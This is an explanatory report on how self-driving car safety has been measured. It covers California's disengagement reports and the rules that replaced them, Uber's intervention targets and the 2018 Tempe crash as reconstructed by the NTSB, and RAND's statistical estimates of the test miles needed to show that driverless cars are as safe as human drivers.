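According to the post, only four companies reported miles without a safety driver. One of them, Cruise, reported no disengagements in 6,400 such miles. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as about one every 2,100 miles. A disengagement also means something different in an empty car, because nobody is there to grab the wheel and the count includes only events such as a software failure or a remote order to stop.

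### Cruise's and Waymo's objections

In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, published an essay called "The Disengagement Myth". Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* quotes its main complaints. Vogt wrote that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists, or out of caution when the car could have handled the situation. He compared this to the urge to grab the wheel from the back seat of someone else's car. He also accused companies of keeping disengagements down by choosing demonstration routes carefully, avoiding areas with cyclists and pedestrians, and limiting the manoeuvres their cars would attempt.

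GM Authority's *GM Cruise Co-Founder and CTO Kyle Vogt Says It's Time for New* (2020) quotes Vogt as saying that the disengagement data was "really great" for giving the public a sense of what was happening on the roads. But he objected to using it to compare companies or to judge whether a car was ready for commercial service. For that, he wanted a statistically sound comparison of automated cars and human drivers in the same environment, and he promised that Cruise would publish one when its cars were ready.

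Vogt had an interest in making this argument, since Cruise tested on difficult streets and its main rival led the ranking. But his point about routes is sound, and it applies equally to companies with good scores.

He also wrote in the essay that in complex city traffic it is "nearly impossible" for even a careful human to avoid touching the wheel. Yet Cruise reported only one disengagement every 28,520 miles for the year in which he published it. Both statements can be true if most of the times Cruise's drivers touched the wheel did not count as disengagements. In that case, the published number would mainly reflect how the company applied the definition of a disengagement.

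Waymo's objection is harder to reconcile with its own publicity. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, an article from the law firm Fenwick, quotes a Waymo tweet stating that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into the company's technology or distinguish it from its competitors. Waymo's 2019 blog post had presented the same metric as evidence of progress, though it added that disengagements alone were not enough and that Waymo relied on a wider range of data. A company could reasonably use the metric to track its own cars without thinking it suitable for ranking rivals, but the tweet rejected both uses.

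### What the reports were useful for

Comparing one company's results from year to year avoids some of the problems of ranking companies, because the definition of a disengagement, the training of test drivers and the choice of roads may stay roughly the same. Waymo's cars drove more than three times as far in California in 2018 as in 2017, and their disengagement rate halved. The software had probably improved, though a shift to easier streets could have produced the same result. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and its disengagements rose from 103 to 244 even though it drove fewer miles. The software may have got worse, or Nuro may have been testing something new, but either way a regulator would have good reason to ask about the change.

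Disengagements also help engineers find faults. Waymo said that disengagements are "actually a good thing" when they occur as it enters new territory or adds new skills, because each one exposes a problem the company can fix. This is a reason to record disengagements, but not to reward companies for having few of them. The DMV also used the reports in discussions with manufacturers about problems.

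Consumer Watchdog valued the reports mainly because the public could read them. In their reports for 2017, several companies explained disengagements with phrases such as "perception discrepancy" and "unwanted maneuver". The DMV made eight companies, including Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Nissan, explain what they meant. Waymo said a perception discrepancy meant that a part of the system, such as a camera, radar or lidar (a laser sensor), had failed to detect an object correctly. Consumer Watchdog welcomed this and asked for more detail, such as how often the cameras or the lidar were at fault, which outsiders would have had little reason to ask about without the reports.

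The group was less careful with the numbers. It wrote that Nuro's cars were "unable to go 700 miles without human intervention" in 2025, but 646 miles was the average distance between takeovers, not the maximum. If takeovers came at random at that rate, about a third of all 700-mile stretches would have passed without one. The group made the same mistake about Waymo in 2018, when it treated the average of 5,596 miles as the furthest Waymo's cars could go.

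Still, the group had some grounds for concluding more broadly from the 2017 reports that the cars were not ready to drive without humans. It noted that most companies' cars went only a few hundred miles between takeovers. Even if nine in ten of those takeovers had been unnecessary, a test driver would have had to step in every few thousand miles. A very low figure is stronger evidence that cars are not ready than a high figure is that they are, because a high figure may result from easy roads, test drivers who are slow to intervene, or lenient decisions about which takeovers to count.

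### Why California dropped the count

The DMV at first planned to expand the reports. Its April 2025 proposal would have made them monthly and included every takeover that a test driver thought appropriate, whatever a later simulation showed. It would have exempted only planned tests and takeovers at the geographic edge of the operating domain. Companies would have had to choose the cause of each takeover from a standard list. They would no longer have decided which takeovers to count, but their scores would have depended more on how cautious their drivers were. The two fleets in the example would have scored 4,500 and 25,000.

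The industry was "collectively opposed", according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which accompanied a revised draft in December 2025. Companies argued that disengagements were no longer a meaningful measure of safety and that they now used more direct ones, such as crash rates compared with those of human drivers. They also argued that disengagements, system failures and stranded cars were all essentially the same event, in which the car reaches a "minimal risk condition". The DMV agreed to drop disengagement reports altogether. Consumer advocates and local transport agencies had also attended the public hearing, but the DMV's explanation of this change relies on the industry's comments.

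The argument about overlap is weak. The new rules define a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip should not continue. A test driver who steers around a cyclist the software missed, and then drives on, never brings the car to such a stop. The claim that the count measured safety poorly is much stronger, and people with no stake in the industry had been making it for years.

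In its Final Statement of Reasons, the California DMV gave as its reason that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The rule's definition was narrower, covering only failures and takeovers that safety required. The DMV's description is closer to the proposal it had just abandoned. If companies were similarly unsure what the rule covered, some may have counted precautionary takeovers while others left them out, and their scores would not be comparable even on identical roads.

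### The measures that replaced it

California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of the new rules, delays most of the new reports until 120 days after the rules take effect. Counted from the rules' approval on 28 April, the delay would end in late August. The last disengagement reports end in November 2025, so there would be no public count of test drivers' takeovers of either kind for about nine months.

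The closest replacement is a monthly report of system failures. A company must report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction has prevented the system from driving reliably, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened otherwise. Precautionary takeovers no longer count, so the two fleets in the example should get similar scores. But the company still decides what a malfunction is. If the software is working as its engineers intended and misjudges a cyclist's speed, one company might call this a malfunction, while another might say the system was working correctly and met a hard case. Drivers' habits also still affect the count, because it includes a malfunction only if the driver takes over.

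For driverless cars, companies must report immobilisations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it away, in person or remotely. San Francisco had received repeated emergency calls about stopped cars, some of which had blocked traffic for hours, but the DMV had learned of these incidents only from the news and social media. The new reports include how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks.

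Immobilisations are harder to dispute than disengagements because other people can see a car blocking the road. However, a stop doesn't count under the definition if a remote assistant gets the car moving by giving it advice, no matter how long the stop lasted. A company could therefore reduce its count by improving its remote help without improving its software, although better remote help would also benefit other road users.

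Hard braking has a numerical definition, which leaves less room for judgement. A company must report an event if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The DMV reasoned that hard braking often means a driver has reacted late, and insurers already use it to score human drivers. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022, according to a study cited in the California State Assembly briefing.

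The hard-braking threshold barely changed from the first proposal, but the final version applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. That excludes many of the city streets where robotaxis operate, including slow streets where many of Waymo's crashes have happened. Braking reports also cover only cars under a testing permit, so they have the same gap as the old disengagement reports. A low count is not always good, since hard braking is sometimes the right response to a child running into the road.

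Police can also now issue a notice when an automated car breaks a traffic law, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This is the only new measure in which the company does not decide whether an event counts. The number of notices will depend on how many officers are nearby and how interested they are, so the notices are better for finding particular faults than for estimating how often automated cars break the law.

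The rules also require a company to complete a minimum test mileage and describe its safety case before it can get a permit. The description can include how the company tests for known and unknown hazards. For driverless cars, it must give the average and longest delays in communication between the car and its remote assistants. The description covers much that a count of events leaves out. But companies can keep much of the supporting evidence to themselves, and the DMV's proposal let them redact confidential business information from the public version. Outsiders may find the description harder to check than the old reports, which at least gave a count of events and a plain-language cause for each.

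The largest improvement is that companies must now report miles and crashes to the state for deployed cars as well as test cars. The crash reports will continue in the same format even if the federal government withdraws its own order. If the DMV publishes the figures, researchers will be able to calculate crash rates for every robotaxi company in California without relying on companies to disclose their mileage voluntarily, as Waymo has done. They still won't be able to adjust those rates fully for difficult roads, because companies must report exact coordinates for each system failure, immobilisation and hard-braking event, but report miles only as totals for each vehicle and type of permit.

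## Uber's test programme before the fatal crash of 2018

Arizona never required disengagement reports, so outsiders learned only from leaked documents how often Uber's test drivers took control there. Uber ran 40 self-driving test cars from a base in Tempe. On 18 March 2018 one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Some employees later blamed the crash partly on pressure to impress the company's new chief executive with a smooth ride.

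### Thirteen miles per intervention

Uber called a takeover an "intervention". Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* describes an internal report on one week of Arizona testing in March 2017. Uber tracked the miles between interventions of any kind and the miles between "critical" ones, which included takeovers to prevent a likely collision. It also tracked the miles between "bad experiences", such as hard braking or a jerk that might startle a passenger.

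On Scottsdale Road, a straight street with several lanes, Uber's cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions and 2 miles between bad experiences. On a loop at Arizona State University, the figures were 1.3 and 7 miles. The cars drove 449 miles on the loop without a critical intervention, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as one every 150 miles.

A year later, Uber was struggling to meet its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, the New York Times reported. Slashdot's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* quotes the article, which drew on 100 pages of company documents and two unnamed people. The target appeared in the documents, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*.

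News reports compared Uber's 13 miles between disengagements with Waymo's 5,600 in California, but Waymo's figure followed California's narrower definition. Uber told BuzzFeed that its own count could include the car handing back control near the end of a trip. In its California filing for 2016, Waymo listed 124 disengagements in 636,000 miles and said it had left out "many thousands" of routine ones. If there were 10,000 of those, its cars went about 63 miles between disengagements of any kind. Uber would still have been well behind, but by a factor of about five instead of 430.

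Uber's own figures also varied widely. Consumer Watchdog found that Uber reported 70,165 interventions over 26,899 miles in California for 2018, or one every 0.38 miles. That is 34 times the rate its Arizona target allowed, a gap too large for software alone to explain. *Uber Metrics for Autonomous Vehicle Performance* quotes a statement Uber made after the crash, which said that the figure could depend heavily on where and how a company tested its software.

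In early March 2017 Uber's drivers took over every 0.8 miles, according to Morris (2017), so even approaching 13 miles between takeovers would have been a large improvement. Some of that improvement probably came from better driving by the cars. But in the autumn of 2017 Uber also changed how its cars reacted to emergencies and how many people watched them, and both changes could reduce the number of takeovers without making the cars drive better.

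### The planned ride

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in 2017 and considered closing the self-driving unit. Boing Boing (2018) quotes a New York Times report that the Arizona team saw his upcoming visit as a critical chance to show progress and wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. Both claims come from unnamed people. If a car only just met the target of 13 miles per intervention, and interventions came at random, it would have completed Uber's 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe without one about 42% of the time.

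The fullest account of the preparations is a November 2018 Business Insider investigation, which relied on seven unnamed current and former employees and on internal emails and documents. In November 2017 a member of the product team sent engineers a document asking for "rider-experience metrics" and allowing one bad experience per ride at a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency actions, such as slamming on the brakes or swerving hard. They said this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

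The reporters based their account of those events on documents they saw, but their account of the motives comes mostly from employees, who said that managers feared for the unit's survival and wanted to impress Khosrowshahi on a ride planned for about April 2018. The documents described in the article don't directly connect the limit on bad experiences to that ride, because the limit was for the year-end demonstration.

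The limit was hard to meet. At the rate on Scottsdale Road in March 2017, a ten-mile ride would have had five bad experiences on average, and only about 4% of rides would have had one or none. The cars had presumably improved by November, but an engineer who had to meet the limit quickly had an obvious reason to make the car react less.

Uber had also prepared carefully for an earlier demonstration, in October 2016, when its truck division, Otto, delivered beer over 120 miles of Colorado highway while the driver sat in the back. Anand reports that Otto rehearsed the route 16 hours a day for a month and went ahead after five consecutive runs without an intervention. Even if Otto had announced those five runs and the delivery in advance, six successes would have shown only that the success rate was above about 61%. Steven Shladover, an automation researcher, told Anand that the rehearsals revealed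 nothing about whether the system was safe, because a few hundred hours of driving would include too few of the mistakes by other drivers that cause crashes.

### The crash, second by second

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs and cameras. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg.

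| Seconds before impact | System's classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Switches between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
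| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Test driver takes the wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later corrected both faults, and in its own simulation the new software began braking more than four seconds before impact.

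A count of interventions could have revealed this weakness only indirectly. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and test drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. If drivers had often taken over to avoid these pedestrians, a log of the reasons for each intervention would have shown the pattern, which a total would have hidden.

Uber had added the one-second delay because the software raised false alarms. During that second the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, without alerting the driver. Afterwards, the car would brake if braking within set limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. A year before the NTSB's final report, Business Insider said that the car could not brake hard in an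 emergency at all, which overstates the restriction.

The delay mattered less than the limits on braking, which covered both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, and that doing so without the limit on build-up would have reduced it to under 20 mph. Both restrictions would have tended to improve Uber's figures, since a car that brakes less abruptly gives its passengers fewer bad experiences and its test driver fewer reasons to take over.

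The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's design switched off whenever the self-driving system was on. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got broadly similar results on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle. Intervention counts could not have revealed that this protection was missing, because it matters only when the self-driving system and the test driver both fail.

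### One driver and a phone

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to one driver. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person to do, and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise used two people.

The test driver in Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and glanced down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash.

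The car's intervention count was zero for the 19 minutes before the crash. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds without incident. The count does not distinguish between a driver who doesn't take over because she isn't watching and one who has no need to. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, so the fatal crash could have been counted as a single intervention.

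The NTSB also cites research showing that people become worse at noticing a system's failures as the failures become rarer. As miles per intervention rise, test drivers can therefore become less watchful and intervene less often, which raises the figure further.

Uber had cameras that could have caught drivers using their phones, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. They still identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber dismissed nine of them. According to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving unit had a technical safety team but no operational safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. These gaps would not have shown up in the intervention count either.

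Just before the crash, Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, warned senior executives in an email, later leaked, that cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" (Fortune, 2018). He wrote that this happened nearly every other day in February 2018. The NTSB counted only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car. Miller may have included human driving and minor scrapes, which could explain much of the difference.

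### Whether the targets caused the crash

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of test drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

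The NTSB's final report does not mention the 13-mile target, the limit on bad experiences or Khosrowshahi's ride, so it leaves open whether any of them was connected to the crash.

Business Insider made the strongest claim, that a desire to impress Khosrowshahi partly motivated the decision to turn off emergency braking. This is plausible because the requirements document and the engineers' email were only two days apart. But the engineers gave a different reason in the email, and it was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow can cause a crash behind it. In 25 of the 37 incidents the NTSB counted, another vehicle hit Uber's car from behind. The engineers may have had both aims, since the same change served both.

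Even if the demonstration did influence the braking rules, it would explain only part of the crash. The system had lost 4.4 of its 5.6 seconds to misclassification before the delay began, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was switched off for technical reasons. The demonstration also doesn't explain why Vasquez was watching her phone.

The link between commercial pressure and the use of a single driver is better documented, because Uber said the change let it run more cars. Employees told Business Insider that it let the company log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers. This was pressure to increase mileage rather than to reduce interventions. Pressure to show progress probably made the testing more dangerous, but nobody has shown that Herzberg would have survived without it. When employees questioned Khosrowshahi about the unit's culture, he told them "we have screwed up",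 according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, but that general admission doesn't establish what caused the crash.

### Fewer interventions without better driving

An intervention count falls when the software improves, because the driver has less to correct, but it also falls when engineers make the car react to fewer things. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a post on the 4brad blog, explains that a car can't brake for everything its sensors pick up, so engineers must choose how certain a detection must be before the car brakes. They can make the ride smoother just by having the car brake for fewer things.

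Suppose a car meets one real hazard every 1,000 miles and misses one in 50 of them. It also brakes for 40 false alarms every 1,000 miles. Engineers then make it wait for stronger evidence before braking. False alarms fall to four per 1,000 miles, but the car now misses one real hazard in five. If the test driver takes over for every false alarm and every missed hazard, interventions fall by almost 90%. A manager who sees only that total would think the car had become far better, even though it now misses a hazard every 5,000 miles instead of every 50,000.

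The disengagement count also falls if test drivers delay taking over. At 45 mph, a car travels 66 feet in each extra second that the driver waits to see whether it will react. Uber trained its drivers to keep their hands over the wheel and take over at once. The NTSB found that Uber based their bonuses on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which is evidence against a direct reward for intervening less. But Business Insider reports that Uber admitted in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", and explains that a focus on miles without human help can make employees reluctant to take control. A driver would have even more reason to hesitate on a demonstration ride with the chief executive in the back.

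Companies can also change what they count. Miller later accused developers of using "absurd definitions" of a disengagement that left thousands of safety-related ones out of the count, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019).

A company can guard against these effects by measuring what the total leaves out. It can stage the same hazards on a test track after every software change, to check that a smoother car still brakes for a pedestrian, and review camera recordings to see whether drivers took over when they should have. *Uber declares itself devoted to safety*, another 4brad post, argues that safe testing depends mainly on drivers taking over when they should, since every prototype makes mistakes.

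When Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and used a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum speed of 25 mph. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018) found that Uber also called for better ways to measure safety but did not fully develop its own.

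## The RAND calculation of how many miles would be enough

A developer has less room to interpret what counts as a crash than what counts as an intervention. But proving that cars are safe by counting crashes takes many miles, because crashes are rare and deaths are much rarer. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes. Researchers who compared this record with human driving could not draw conclusions about injuries or deaths because the cars had not driven enough miles.

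In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive without a failure to show that they were no worse than human drivers. They also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the cars' failure rate, and how many to show that the cars were better than human drivers. Their benchmark was the record of American drivers in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

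### Driving without a death

If the chance of a death in any one mile is p, the chance of completing that mile without a death is 1 − p. If every mile carries the same risk and the miles are independent, the chance of completing n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles and nobody has died. A high death rate would make that record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

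(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is very small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n.

Solving the same equation for distance gives n = 3/p, the number of miles needed for a chosen bound p. For the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

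The 95% means that a fleet with the human death rate would get through the test without a death only 5% of the time, and a worse fleet even less often. It is not the probability that the fleet is as safe as human drivers. The fleet would need about 420 million miles for 99% confidence and about 64 million for 50%, a level that Kalra and Paddock note the car industry sometimes uses for components.

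### Measuring the rate and proving an improvement

A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, and its death rate then has to be estimated from the number of deaths. When events happen at random, their number typically varies by about the square root of its average. If a fleet would average 96 deaths over some distance, the actual count will typically be about 10 higher or lower, or 10%. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice as far, to 20% either way, so a company would need to observe about 96 deaths to measure the death rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same 100 cars.

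A test of whether a fleet is safer than human drivers can go wrong in two ways. The data might make the fleet look safer when it isn't, and the confidence level limits the chance of that. The fleet might also be safer without the data showing it. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real improvement.

The 275-million-mile test has little statistical power. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing it without a death, so a fleet that could save many lives would usually fail. Even a fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

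Kalra and Paddock's formula for a test with 95% confidence and 80% power is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where H is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate. The 1.645 comes from the confidence level and the 0.842 from the power. If the fleet's death rate is 20% below the human one, n is about 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the distance to 5 billion, but the test would then miss the improvement half the time.

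| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The formula squares the gap between the two rates, H − λ, so proving a small improvement takes far more miles than proving a large one. Proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, about nineteen times as many as proving a 20% improvement. The formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few deaths, as it does for large improvements, but an exact calculation gives about 1.8 billion miles for a fleet with half the human death rate and about 580 million for one with a fifth of it.

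Ten million miles is too few for statistical conclusions about deaths but can be enough for conclusions about crashes. Paddock was too sweeping in saying, in Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars*, that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. Human drivers would have about 19 reported crashes over that distance. If a fleet had 11 or fewer, that would show with 95% confidence that it crashed less often than human drivers. A fleet with half the human crash rate would have 11 or fewer about three times in four.

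### California's minimum mileage

Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for its 2026 testing rules, a company must complete 50,000 miles with test drivers, covering the whole intended operating domain, before it tests ordinary cars without them. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash puts the upper bound on the crash rate at 60 per million miles. That is about 16 times Kalra and Paddock's estimate for human drivers, which is 3.82 per million miles including unreported crashes. A car that crashed as often as the average human driver would have an 83% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without a crash.

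A company whose cars drove 50,000 miles without killing anyone would have almost no evidence about their death rate. It could rule out only a rate more than about 5,500 times that of human drivers.

For heavy trucks the minimum is 500,000 miles, of which 400,000 can be in other states. Driving that distance without a crash would put the upper bound on the crash rate at 6 per million miles, about 1.6 times the human estimate. A truck that crashed as often as the average driver would have a 15% chance of a clean record, so this would be a much more demanding test if the state required a clean record. The comparison is rough because the human figure covers all vehicles and a heavy truck does more damage when it crashes.

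But the state sets no maximum number of crashes for either minimum distance. The company must submit its crash reports, system failures and hard-braking events from the previous year, and the DMV can ask for more information before it decides. A car that crashed every 10,000 miles would almost certainly crash within the minimum distance, which would give the DMV a reason to refuse the permit.

The bounds also apply to the car and its test driver together. If the test driver prevented five crashes in 50,000 miles, the company could still report zero crashes, although its software alone would have crashed about 100 times per million miles.

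Before a company can offer the public a driverless service in ordinary cars, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment requires another 50,000 miles, this time without a driver. These miles are better evidence about the software, although a record with no crashes would still leave an upper bound of 60 crashes per million miles. The legal blog Inside Global Tech puts the total before driverless deployment at 100,000 miles for a car and a million for a truck. The company must also certify that it "is satisfied" that its vehicles are safe. The DMV can revoke a permit if the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk, but Inside Global Tech notes that the rules don't define unreasonable risk.

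In proposing the rules, the DMV said it would check the "completeness" of a company's safety case when the company applied. A complete safety case could still contain weak evidence. The minimum mileage screens out very poor systems and makes companies remove the human driver in stages.

### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three applies only if every mile carries the same risk, which isn't true of driving. According to the blog Driverless Future, about a quarter of the miles Americans drove in 2015 were on interstate highways, but only about 12% of fatal crashes happened there. An interstate mile was therefore about half as likely as an average mile to include a fatal crash. A company that drove its 275 million miles entirely on interstates, without a death, would have shown only that its cars were no more than about twice as deadly as human drivers on those roads. The blog suggests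 counting hours or junctions instead of miles, which would at least give companies less reason to accumulate easy highway miles.

The miles also have to be independent. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet may run the same software and meet the same problem on the same day. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road, according to the California State Assembly briefing. A shared fault could cause several crashes in the same way. If crashes came in groups of three, groups would be a third as frequent as crashes, and a company would need three times as many miles without a crash to show the same crash rate.

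The blog Driverless Future criticises Kalra and Paddock for counting deaths instead of fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. The criticism is fair but makes little difference. Using fatal crashes in 2015, the blog gets 291 million miles instead of 275 million.

Software updates are a bigger problem. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would drive about 22 million miles a year, so if the company updated the software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. Even if a version never crashed, that would be barely enough to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, and far too little to conclude anything about deaths.

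Driverless Future argues that updates should count in the cars' favour. After one car crashes, engineers can correct the fault across the whole fleet, which is impossible with human drivers, so the failure rate falls with experience. If every update made the cars safer, miles driven on older software would make the current cars look more dangerous than they are. But an update can also introduce a fault, and Uber's engineers made their cars' ride smoother partly by making them react to fewer things. A company therefore can't assume that its newest software is at least as safe as the software that drove most of its miles.

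Finally, the calculation treats the human rate as a known number. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. That increased the distance a fleet would need to drive without a death from 173 million miles to 275 million. NHTSA's figures for 2023 give a rate of about 1.26, which lowers the distance to 238 million. The human crash rate is even less certain, because many crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock say that a test allowing for uncertainty in the human rate would need more miles than theirs.

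Most of these problems make the true distance longer than RAND's figure. Strigini (2025) defends the calculation for this reason in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. If a company's evidence is inadequate even when every assumption favours it, the company has no need to argue about the assumptions.

### Hazards that a car seldom meets

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that fixing every fault that driverless cars encounter may leave them almost as dangerous as before, because the road contains a very large number of hazards that are each extremely rare.

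Suppose that two cars each meet a hazard they can't handle once every million miles on average. Car A has ten such hazards and meets each one about once every 10 million miles. Car B has 10,000 and meets each one about once every 10 billion miles. Engineers fix each hazard permanently the first time it appears. After 30 million miles, Car A has met about 95% of its hazards, so it now meets an unfixed one only about once every 20 million miles. Car B has met about 30 of its 10,000 hazards and is only 0.3% safer.

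Both companies could truthfully say that they had fixed every problem found in 30 million miles of driving. Someone could tell the cars apart by how often new problems were still appearing, but not from a list of fixes. Car B's engineers would need to make the car respond safely to hazards it had never encountered, for example by slowing down whenever it could not reliably identify what was ahead.

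Edward Adams found a similar pattern in large IBM software systems, where more than 60% of the faults were so rare that each appeared, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing a few that appear every five years. The IBM study doesn't show how road hazards are distributed. If most of the remaining danger comes from a few common hazards, developers will find and remove it fairly quickly through test driving, and Koopman's argument will matter much less.

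### Adding other evidence

The limit on what testing can prove is older than driverless cars. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two software reliability researchers in London, considered commercial aviation's requirement that the chance of an accident be at most one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without an accident to show this, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. They concluded that test flights before certification could add almost nothing to engineers' existing confidence in an aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software the same year.

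Littlewood and Strigini's argument was Bayesian, meaning that it started with how confident someone was before the test and calculated how much the test should change that confidence. RAND's calculation uses only the miles. Strigini considers this unrealistic, because anyone developing a car would take many precautions that give some reason to trust it before it reaches the road.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the Bayesian approach to RAND's problem. The assessor states how confident she is that the car has met an engineering goal, such as being 100 times as safe as human drivers, and doesn't need a detailed opinion about every possible death rate. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with her statement, so the result doesn't depend on optimism she never expressed.

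In the simplest case, the least favourable possibility is that a car which misses the goal is only slightly worse than human drivers, because such a car is the hardest to detect. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the car has met the goal. Her odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test has to roughly double her odds. A car 100 times as safe as human drivers is about twice as likely as one at the human rate to go 69 million miles without a death, so she needs a test of that distance, which is a quarter of RAND's.

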